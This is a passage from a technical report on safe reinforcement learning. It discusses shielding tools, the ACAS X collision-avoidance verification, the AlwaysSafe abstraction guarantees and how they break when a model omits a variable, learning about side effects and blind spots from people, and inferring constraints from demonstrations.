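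Proven transitions also have a drawback, because cells don't record the exact state. If the level rises by 0.6 litres every second, a correct model with one-litre bands must allow it either to stay in its band or to move up one each second. Over ten seconds the model therefore allows a rise of ten bands, although the water rises only 6 litres. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. Könighofer and colleagues mention other approaches to continuous systems, including one that uses zonotopes, geometric shapes that can enclose all the states a system might reach. They caution that shields are harder to compute for continuous systems.

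### The 2026 toolchain around TempestPy

Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield also had to connect research software to their own training code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a library for the programming language Python that removes most of this work. It builds on Tempest, a program that computes shields, and plugs into Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. What remains for the user is mostly the modelling:

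| The user supplies | What it determines |
|---|---|
| A model in PRISM's language | The abstract states, the actions and what can follow each action |
| A safety property | Which states to avoid, and for how many steps |
| A threshold | How much risk an action may carry |
| A translation function | Which abstract state matches what the agent currently observes |

The user first chooses the features of the environment that are relevant to the safety property and drops the others. In a grid with lava, this may leave only the agent's coordinates. The translation function then reads these coordinates from each observation. In a continuous environment, the function also has to sort the measured values into cells. In one short example, the property is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 5%. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action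 in every abstract state once, before training, and looks the values up afterwards.

The user must also decide how to treat each source of uncertainty. TempestPy accepts both ordinary Markov decision processes and games in which an adversary picks some of the outcomes. An adversary is suitable when the user wants a worst-case guarantee or, as Könighofer and colleagues add, has too little data to estimate probabilities. In their demonstration, they model a second drone as trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds whatever the second drone does. They advise against using an adversary for sensor and motor failures, which are rare. Leaving such failures out is too optimistic, but an adversary that could make every sensor fail at every step would leave the agent with no safe action.

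Modeling another agent as an adversary means the user doesn't have to estimate the probabilities of its moves, but the user still has to list the moves it can make. If the second drone can fly diagonally and the model allows only north, south, east and west, the real worst case can be worse than the one in the model.

The paper demonstrates the workflow in MiniGrid Safe, a set of small grid worlds that comes with the library. One world has slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent slips with a fixed probability of 10%, and the model keeps the probabilities. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent soon earned high rewards and had only a few accidents. In another world, an opponent patrols a fixed route, but the model treats it as an adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid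 the opponent and was caught more and more often.

In these worlds the software generates the PRISM model from the definition of the environment, so the user does not have to write one. The model and the environment agree by construction, and no translation function is necessary. The demonstrations therefore test the software well, but they cannot show how often people make modelling mistakes or what effects those mistakes have. For other environments, the paper calls building a faithful model "a formidable challenge". Tempest also lists every abstract state individually, which limits it to small models. The developers plan to address these two problems with automatic translation for robotics and multi-agent software and with more compact calculations.

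### ACAS X: a model for airliners

The aviation industry has spent years developing such a model to prevent collisions. Large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration started a complete redesign, called ACAS X, to handle busier skies and drones. Its advice depends on a hand-written decision process, much as a shield's decisions do, although ACAS X is not a reinforcement learning agent.

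*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) traces ACAS X's decision model to a 2010 report by Mykel Kochenderfer and J. P. Chryssanthacopoulos for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The model is a Markov decision process that gives the probabilities that two aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without advice to the pilot. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each piece of advice carries a small one, because interruptions disturb pilots. A computer used this model to calculate a table of scores for every available piece of advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and interpolates between the nearest entries.

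The design assumes that pilots begin to follow an instruction within 5 seconds and change their vertical speed with an acceleration of at least g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the instruction strengthens an earlier one, the design assumes that they respond within 3 seconds and with an acceleration of at least g/3.

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table against a second model, which contains no probabilities and comes straight from the physics. Both aircraft fly in a straight line as seen from above, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps its vertical speed. The system knows all positions and speeds perfectly. If r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the pilot's own aircraft and v the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, then in a head-on encounter

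r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

where the prime marks a rate of change. The pilot may choose any acceleration a that brings the aircraft to the advised speed at least as fast as the design assumes. Before reacting, the pilot may accelerate up or down by as much as g/3.

A short calculation shows how much the assumptions about pilots matter. Suppose an aircraft is flying level, an intruder approaches head-on at the same height, and the pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reacts at once gains the necessary 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. A pilot who flies level for 5 seconds before reacting needs about 10.6 seconds. If the model also allows for a pilot who accelerates downward at g/3 during those 5 seconds, the climb is certain to be enough only after about 30 seconds.

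The researchers used KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about such systems, to derive a formula for when an instruction is safe. If the formula holds and the assumptions are true, no near collision can follow. They then applied the formula to the table's grid of 648,591,384,375 situations. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3%, in which the table's advice failed the test although another instruction would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes situations in which no instruction passed, so not all of them were safe.

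In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above descends at the same rate. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both carry on, they will cross in altitude and then pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table instead returns "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder, still descending, passes 67 feet below. The researchers traced the error mainly to how the table estimated the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

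Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because the first proof assumed that the pilot would follow each instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a moment later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also accepted advice that a later instruction could make safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million. Both extremes come from the longest reaction time tested, and the 28-fold difference between them comes from one assumption about what pilots do before responding. The lower figure assumes that they hardly change their vertical speed, and the higher one that they may accelerate at up to g/2.

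The proof covers every point in its safe regions, but the comparison with the table covers only the grid points. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, since advice interpolated between two safe points might still be unsafe. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. The model itself omits sensor errors, intruders with their own avoidance systems and turning aircraft. In the terms used for shields, an intruder's turn is a transition missing from the model. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real airspace.

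### Is a given model a reasonable assumption?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work to expect from users. Simão and colleagues, whose AlwaysSafe algorithm needs an abstract model from the start, call that "a reasonable assumption". They argue that nobody should deploy a learning agent in a typical application without thoroughly understanding what makes it dangerous, so the knowledge has to exist anyway. They add that most features of a state usually matter only for the reward, not for safety. To keep a robot arm from overheating, it may be enough to record how often its motor ran in the last hour. Someone can keep a mobile robot off the stairs by marking them on its map, regardless of the robot's destination.

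They also give a procedure for choosing the variables when people know which ones influence which. It starts with the variables that the cost depends on directly, then keeps adding every variable that, under some action, affects one already included, until there are none left to add. For the tank, it starts with the water level and adds the valve and the flows, but not the temperature. If the tank had a relief valve that opened when the water got too hot, the temperature would affect the level, so the procedure would add both the temperature and the heater.

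Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take the opposite view. They estimate probabilities from data because they say the usual requirement, knowing the safety-relevant dynamics, is "seldom met in practice".

The two positions concern different parts of the model, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who understands a hazard well enough to deploy a machine plausibly knows which outcomes are forbidden and which variables lead to them, but may not know that a camera catches 6% of those who pass it. AlwaysSafe needs such numbers too, because it calculates expected costs from the abstract model's transition probabilities. The argument from deployment does little to show that users will have them, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the stronger case on this point.

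Besides the state abstraction and the labels, their own method needs either the transition graph or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Without one of these, no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. In their experiments, the samples come from a simulator that can try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. For a real machine, somebody would have to write that simulator or find existing data that covers the same states and actions.

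The same dispute arises on a much larger scale over "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want advanced AI systems to come with a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, relative to a model of the world. They grade these world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no model. The levels in between include simulators learned from data (level 1), models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (level 4). An obvious objection is that nobody can write an accurate model of a world full of people, when even two aircraft and one pilot's reaction time are so hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be complete,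 because the necessary detail depends on the task and the safety specification. That makes the goal more realistic, but somebody still has to decide which details are safe to leave out.

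## When a variable that matters is left out

Dropping a variable from a safety model assumes that the variable does not affect safety. Simão and colleagues state exactly when that assumption is justified, and their AlwaysSafe algorithm relies on the condition in every training episode. If the model omits a variable that affects safety, the algorithm can exceed its cost bound indefinitely while its own calculations show no violation.

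### When it is safe to drop a variable

AlwaysSafe is meant to keep the expected cost of every training episode at or below a bound c. It works in CMDPs with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. The agent starts with the abstract model but doesn't know the rewards or the full transition function.

Write φ(s) for the abstract state that corresponds to the full state s. Simão and colleagues call φ *cost-model-irrelevant* if any two states s₁ and s₂ with the same abstract state satisfy two equations for every action a and every abstract state k:

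C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summed over all s′ with φ(s′) = k

The first equation requires the action to have the same cost in both states. The second requires the probability of reaching any given abstract state to be the same from both. Neither equation includes rewards, so the two states may have different rewards.

Simão and colleagues prove that the previous section's procedure for choosing variables always produces such an abstraction for factored CMDPs, in which the next value of each variable depends only on a known list of variables. The proof does not apply if the list is incomplete. If nobody has recorded that hot water opens a relief valve, the procedure drops the temperature from the tank model, and the second equation fails.

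The paper's running example is the coin-flip problem from earlier, now with a biased coin. Its six states combine a step counter x (0, 1 or 2) with the result y of the flip (0 or 1). The first action, whichever it is, leads to y = 0 with probability 0.9 and to y = 1 with probability 0.1. The second action then has these results:

| State | Probability | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s10 (x = 1, y = 0) | 0.9 | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost 0 |
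| s11 (x = 1, y = 1) | 0.1 | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 0 |

Action a has cost 1 and action b has cost 0, whatever the value of y. The abstract model can therefore drop y and keep only three states. The agent still needs y to choose the action that earns the reward.

### One calculation, two policies

AlwaysSafe computes its policies with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are u_t(s, a), the probability that the agent is in full state s at step t and takes action a, and z_t(k, a), the same probability for abstract state k. In simplified form, the program is:

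```
maximise    Σ u_t(s, a) · (estimated reward + margin)
such that   u fits some transition function within the ranges
                estimated from data
            z_t(k, a) = Σ u_t(s, a) over all s that map to k
            z fits the given abstract transitions
            Σ z_t(k, a) · abstract cost(k, a) ≤ c
```

The margin is largest for actions the agent has rarely tried, which encourages exploration. The last line is the safety constraint, and its costs come from the abstract model.

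The solution yields an abstract policy and a ground policy. The abstract policy chooses actions in proportion to z, so it does not depend on the dropped variables. In the six-state problem with c = 0.1, it takes action a with probability 0.1 whenever x = 1. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 and its expected reward is 0.18. The ground policy chooses actions in proportion to u and can use every variable. Once the agent has learned the transitions, this policy always takes b in s11 and takes a in s10 with probability 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. Its expected cost is still 0.1, but its expected reward rises to 0.2, the best possible within the bound.

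The abstract policy's expected cost never exceeds the bound c (Theorem 4.1). This is because, under a cost-model-irrelevant abstraction, the policy has the same expected cost in the full environment as in the abstract model, where the program has already limited it to c. The guarantee holds however little the agent has learned about the full transitions.

The ground policy has no such protection early on, because the program can use the most favourable transition probabilities in the estimated ranges. Suppose the agent correctly estimates the probability of reaching s10 as 0.9, with a margin of 0.1 either way. The program can use 0.8 instead and take action a in s10 with probability 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The real expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is over the bound of 0.1.

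AlwaysSafe therefore tests the ground policy before using it. It computes the highest expected cost that the policy could have under any transition function in the ranges, and falls back on the abstract policy if the result exceeds c. This test can be too strict, because the best policy often has an expected cost of exactly c and fails if its worst-case expected cost is even slightly higher. A refined version computes the ground policy with the bound βc instead of c, starting at β = 1, and lowers β until the policy passes the test against the original c. If no policy can meet the lowered bound, the algorithm uses the abstract policy.

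Theorem 4.4 applies to all these versions. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is chosen in advance, no training episode uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds c. The proof assumes that the true transition function lies within the estimated ranges, and δ allows for the chance that it does not. The proof also assumes that the abstract model is correct, but δ does not account for the chance that it is wrong.

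### Three tests with a correct model

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small tasks, with 100 runs of each. They compared it with OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that has no abstract model and learns everything, including costs, from experience.

| Task | What the abstraction drops | Steps per episode | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states in a cycle, where moving earns a reward but costs 1 | The whole state | 6 | 3 |
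| The six-state problem | y | 2 | 0.1 |
| A walk beside a cliff on a 4 × 6 grid | Nothing | 15 | 2 |

AlwaysSafe stayed within the bound on all three problems. On the first two, only the version that tightens the bound also reached the highest reward possible within it. On the six-state problem, the version with the simple test never switched from the abstract policy to the ground policy. With the bound fixed at 0.9c, the same version switched after about 500 episodes but still fell short of the best reward. Using the ground policy without any test broke the bound on this problem.

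In the cliff task, costs depend on both coordinates, so neither could be left out and the agent had a full safety model from the start. By staying away from the edge, it kept within the bound and also lost less reward while learning than OptCMDP, which exceeded the bound for hundreds of episodes.

These results support the algorithm's design, but their link to Theorem 4.4 is weaker because the ranges in the experiments were narrower than the theory requires and did not depend on δ, as Simão and colleagues explain in their supplement. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) reports a later and larger set of experiments, which also assumed that the agent knew which states could follow each state. This knowledge is part of the transition graph, and somebody has to supply it too.

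The abstract model was exact in every test. The 2021 paper leaves open how AlwaysSafe performs with an approximate one, and Simão's thesis still lists the question as future work two years later. The researchers believe the algorithms would remain useful if the model were only partly known. They may be right, but the algorithms could still violate their safety bound in that case.

### A cost that is missing from the model

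The following example is this report's own. Suppose everyone believes that action b has cost 0 in s11, but its true cost is 1. For instance, y might indicate whether someone is standing behind a machine, and b might make the machine reverse. The two states that the abstraction merges now have different costs for b, so the first equation fails. The designer has dropped a variable that matters, but the abstract model still gives b a cost of 0.

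The policy that is optimal under this wrong model takes a in s10 with probability 0.111 and always takes b in s11. Its real expected cost is

0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2,

which is twice the bound. Falling back on the abstract policy hardly helps:

| Policy | Expected cost in the model | Real expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground policy after learning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Abstract policy | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
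| Always b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row shows that a policy within the bound still exists. AlwaysSafe would not choose it, because in the model that policy wastes the whole cost allowance.

More training doesn't correct the error. The first time the agent takes b in s11, it incurs a cost of 1 where the model has 0, which shows that the model is wrong. But AlwaysSafe uses its data to estimate only rewards and transitions. It takes the costs in both the linear program and the test of the ground policy from the abstract model. After 5,000 episodes with the learned policy, the total cost would be about 1,000, although the bound allows 500, and the algorithm's calculation would still show no violation. Learning slightly increases the cost here, because the agent discovers that b earns a reward in s11 and takes it every time instead of 90% of the time. OptCMDP, which broke the bound in the paper's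 experiments, would eventually do better because it estimates costs from experience.

If only the costs are wrong, the size of the damage follows from a simple identity:

real cost = modelled cost + Σ u_t(s, a) · (C(s, a) − abstract cost(φ(s), a))

Each missing cost counts in proportion to how often the agent incurs it, so a rare hazard adds little to the average unless something attracts the agent to it, as the reward in s11 does.

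Omitting a variable can also make the second equation false. Simão's thesis includes a taxi that must never run out of fuel, and its abstraction drops the passenger's location and destination, which is correct in the simulator. But if a real taxi used twice as much fuel with a passenger on board, two states with the same position and fuel level would lead to different fuel levels. The abstract policy could then leave the taxi stranded even though every cost in the model was right.

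An absolute shield can tolerate a dropped variable more easily, as long as the designer knows the variable exists. The water tank model does not record how many taps are open, but it allows for any outflow from 0 to 1 litre per second, which covers every case and keeps the model conservative. The same approach can make an expected-cost model useless. A cautious designer who knew that b was sometimes dangerous, but not when, could assign it the full cost of 1 everywhere. Both actions would then have a cost of 1 whenever x = 1, and no policy could meet a bound of 0.1.

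Learning the abstract model from data raises a further problem. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent that observes only abstract states may collect samples that depend on one another, so most standard guarantees for learned models no longer apply directly. They recover some guarantees with mathematics that allows for this dependence, but these cover the agent's performance and not whether it respects a separate safety cost. Other methods revise their abstraction when the agent encounters danger. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) proves that every reachable unsafe state will eventually map to an unsafe abstract state, but the proof relies on exploration eventually reaching all of those unsafe states.

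### A pedestrian away from a crossing

A fatal accident in 2018 shows the same kind of gap in a hand-designed system outside reinforcement learning. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the car approached at 45 miles per hour.

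The car's radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). At that speed, the car was still more than 100 metres away. But the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk. In the investigators' words, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The classification mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the system alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" for about five seconds. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it treated her as travelling in the same direction as the car, in the neighbouring lane. The system therefore put someone walking across the road into the same abstract state as something moving along it. Their next positions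 differ, so the second equation fails. Better radar would not have fixed this, because no available category combined "pedestrian" with "away from a crosswalk".

The representation was one of several failures. A human operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but she braked a second after the collision, according to Streetsblog SF (2019).

### Asking people what is missing

If the agent can't discover a missing variable safely, a person may be able to point it out. Researchers have studied this problem mainly as negative side effects, which *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines as immediate, undesired and unmodelled effects of an agent's actions. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent has to push a box across a room. Its model doesn't include keeping the rug clean, so it may dirty the rug by pushing the box over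 it.

Gaps in a model are hard to avoid. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) attributes them partly to two old problems in artificial intelligence: nobody can list every condition an action depends on, or every indirect consequence it may have. Designers also leave out details on purpose to keep the computation manageable.

A person can give an agent negative feedback for dirtying a rug, and the agent can learn a penalty from it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) points out that how fast the agent learns depends on its state representation. An agent that cannot perceive rugs will receive praise and blame for actions that look identical to it. The paper therefore lets the person change the room instead, through small adjustments, such as rolling up the rug, that do not stop the agent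 from completing its task. This reduced side effects in the paper's experiments, and it works even if the agent never learns what a rug is, but someone has to notice the hazard first and be able to remove it.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) try to identify where an agent's representation leaves out information it needs. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. A simulator state is a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the agent.

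Under this definition, a single objection from a person proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it isn't. If an ambulance is present in 1% of the situations that look alike, a person who checks 100 of them at random will approve every time with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The method therefore estimates how reliable the feedback is, combines the judgements for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody has checked. At run time, the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

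The researchers tested this on two altered video games, with a program in the role of the human helper. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high near a copper pipe brings a penalty of 100, but the agent cannot tell copper from steel. These are the results with a lenient helper, who objects only to serious mistakes:

| How the agent learned about its blind spots | Reward | Steps on which it asked for help |
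|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −316 | 0% |
| It always asks | 12.7 | 100% |
| The helper watched it and corrected its mistakes | −125 | 14% |
| It watched demonstrations and treated every difference from its own choice as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| It watched demonstrations, and the helper then cleared the harmless differences | −373 | 5% |

Corrections let the agent recover more than half of the reward it lost by never asking, with a seventh of the effort of always asking. Surprisingly, in the last row, more accurate feedback led to a worse result than no help at all. A good demonstrator flies low well before reaching a copper pipe. At that point the agent's preference for flying higher is still acceptable, so the helper approved it. The agent then flew high without asking and reached dangerous positions that no demonstration had covered. Corrections do cover these positions, because the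 agent is in control, but they require someone who can intervene in time.

The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an ambulance may be larger than most cars. If nothing in the agent's features correlates with a hazard, the classifier has nothing to generalise from. A map of blind spots also only shows the agent when not to trust its own choice, without repairing the representation.

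*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) covers the opposite case, in which the agent can perceive every relevant feature but doesn't know which ones it may change. The agent sorts the features into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until someone says otherwise. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile.

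Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It never asks about one of the boxes and one of the doors, because no route it would choose involves them, whatever it is allowed to change. It then looks for the question whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose it can ask only one question, and the route over the carpet is worth 10, a route that only requires opening a door is worth 4, and the best route already known to be safe is worth 0. If it asks about the door, it could miss the route worth 10, since the carpet might be the only thing it may change. If it asks about the carpet, the most it could miss is the route worth 4, so it asks about the carpet.

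Treating unknown features as locked is a conservative default. The robot will not harm anything on its list without permission, but it may be left with no permitted route. A sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with that case by having the robot ask as few questions as possible, on average, to find a safe policy or prove that there is none. Both the default and the questions, however, apply only to features in the robot's model, so a robot whose model has no cat will not ask whether it may leave the door open. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete Markov decision process apart from the user's wishes.

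### When the model contains the variable but the agent cannot see it

Designers sometimes drop a variable because the agent cannot measure it. They can instead keep it in the model and have the shield account for its possible values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) does this for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state.

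Their shield keeps a set B of all the states that the environment could be in, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : s′ can follow some s in B after action a, and s′ can produce o }

The shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set of states that could result. Carr and colleagues mention a light switch that is harmless except during a gas leak. If the model includes leaks and nothing the agent has observed rules one out, then B, the set of states the agent could be in, contains one with gas in the room, and the shield blocks the switch. If the model leaves gas out, the switch looks harmless in every state in B and the shield permits it, even though the agent observes the same thing in both cases.

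The shield needs a transition graph but no probabilities. If the agent only has to avoid certain states, a conservative graph, which may include extra transitions, is enough. (One sentence in the paper states this the wrong way round, but the formal definition is clear.) If the agent must also be certain of reaching a goal eventually, the graph has to be exact. An extra transition could make a dead end appear to have a way out, and the shield would then let the agent enter it.

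Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds with hidden information, such as a robot's position beyond the agent's field of view. They counted how many of 5,000 episodes contained a violation, averaged over the six worlds:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
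| Shield gradually removed after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Giving an unshielded agent the set B as extra information helped it learn but did not make it safe, because B summarises what has happened so far and the agent still had to learn from experience where each action might lead. Some agents also learned much faster with the shield. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with a shield it reached the exit after about 47.

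The shield's caution did little to help learning in a game called *Evade*, where the agent has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. Many of the collisions that the shield prevented were very unlikely, so agents without a shield earned almost as much reward. The agent sees only nearby squares but can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. In one run, the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, and the agent scanned instead, which reduced the number of possible states. The models also grow quickly. *Evade* has 4,232 states on a grid of only 6 × 6 squares, although the researchers could still compute every shield within a few minutes.

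The shields came from models of the same grid worlds in which the agents trained, so the zeros in the table do not show what happens when the model is wrong. The transition graph, the list of states, and the list of observations each state can produce must all be right. If a gas detector can stay silent during a leak but the model does not include that possibility, a silent detector removes every state with a leak from B, and the shield lets the agent turn on the light.

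## Wrong constraints and wrong sensor readings

A shield that tracks every relevant variable and uses exactly the right dynamics can still allow harm if its safety property forbids the wrong things or the sensors report the wrong state. Improving the dynamics model does not correct either fault.

### Inferring a rule from people who obey it

Experts often follow rules they cannot state exactly. For example, drivers keep larger distances from trucks and slow down on crowded roads, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. It usually starts from a known reward and assumes the experts pursue it, so any reward they pass up is a sign of a constraint.

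Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a probability calculation. They assume that an expert chooses a run ξ with total reward R(ξ) with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), so better runs are more likely but experts sometimes make mistakes. Let C be a set of forbidden states and actions that rules out none of the N demonstrations. The probability of seeing those demonstrations is then

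P(demonstrations | C) = e^(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

Z(C) = Σ e^R(ξ), summed over all runs that C permits

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the most likely C is the one with the smallest Z(C). It rules out as many high-reward runs as possible without ruling out anything an expert did. On its own, this criterion would forbid everything the experts did not do. To avoid that, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, always the one that rules out the runs with the most total probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold.

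### Forbidden or merely useless

A small grid shows what we can and cannot learn from the calculation. A robot moves from S to G one square at a time and loses one point of reward with each move. The # squares are walls.

```
S  1  G
.  #  .
.  2  .
.  #  .
.  3  .
```

If the robot never doubles back, it has three routes: a 2-move route through square 1, a 6-move route through square 2 and a 10-move route through square 3. Suppose squares 1 and 3 are both open shafts, and ten experts all cross at square 2.

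| Squares that C forbids | Probability that one expert crosses at 2 | Probability that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | 98.2% | 83% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 100% |

The demonstrations make it almost certain that square 1 is forbidden. They give almost no evidence about square 3, because anyone who can cross at square 2 has no reason to go further down. Ten experts would very probably behave the same way if square 3 were ordinary floor. Forbidding square 1 improves Scobee and Sastry's measure of fit by 4.0, and then forbidding square 3 improves it by 0.018. They used a threshold of 0.1, so their algorithm would stop after square 1. If the robot's next job is to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, the shortest route leads into the second shaft.

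With a threshold of zero, the algorithm would forbid square 3 as well. That happens to be right here, but if square 3 were floor, the robot would make a pointless detour. No threshold is right in both cases, because the data are the same.

Scobee and Sastry had this problem in a test on a 9 × 9 grid. Given 100 demonstrations of agents travelling from the bottom left to the bottom right, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent heading right would have made that move anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three harmless squares as forbidden.

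Most of the field prefers small constraint sets. Liu and colleagues describe the goal as finding the minimum set that best explains the expert data, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the size of the set. Preferring small sets keeps the agent from merely copying the experts, but it is a poor default for a shield because, among rules that fit the demonstrations about equally well, it favours those that permit the most. The conservative choice would be to forbid whatever nobody has shown to be safe, which Scobee and Sastry try to avoid. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole set of cost functions consistent with the expert's behaviour, without picking one.

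### How often agents break inferred rules

Measuring how well inference works requires knowing the true constraint, so Liu and colleagues set the constraints themselves, trained expert agents that knew them, and gave only the experts' runs to four inference methods. They then trained new agents on the inferred constraints and counted the share of runs that broke the true ones. In five simulated robot tasks, this share ranged from 0% to 100%, and no method was best in all five. In a task based on recordings of real highway traffic, 14% to 33% of runs broke a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and 19% to 41% broke a minimum distance of 20 metres. The method that broke these limits least often also received by far the least reward.

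Those experts obeyed the rule in every demonstration. When Liu and colleagues mixed in runs that broke it, the new agents broke it more often too. Scobee and Sastry's formula shows why, because it gives zero likelihood to any constraint that even one demonstration violates. A single careless expert can therefore remove a real rule from consideration. Later methods are less strict and give each step a probability φ of being safe.

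According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), the softer version also has problems. It scores a whole run by multiplying e^R(ξ) by the φ of every step. One unfamiliar step with φ near zero can therefore bring the whole score close to zero, however well the agent recovers afterwards, which makes the agent too cautious. But ten doubtful steps with φ = 0.5 reduce the score only by a factor of about 1,000, and 7 extra points of reward make up for that, because e⁷ is about 1,100. The agent may then take a dangerous route because the reward is high. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead assess each step separately and try to keep the estimated value of unfamiliar states below that of the nearest demonstrated ones. Their agent still explores during training, so it can enter unsafe states while it learns.

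*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that avoids that exploration. It learns the dynamics near the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed course would have earned more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as a violation, because an optimal expert would have taken any better course that was allowed. By this reasoning, square 1 in the grid is a violation and square 3 remains undecided, which is as much as the demonstrations can support. The researchers prove the argument for a perfectly optimal expert and exact predictions. In practice, the method has to estimate both the dynamics and the value of the state where a changed course ends, so it can mislabel some courses.

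They tested it on robots that steer through four mazes with unknown obstacles. The table shows the share of time steps a robot spent inside an obstacle. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also needs data from possibly unsafe runs.

| Maze | Robot with the true map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
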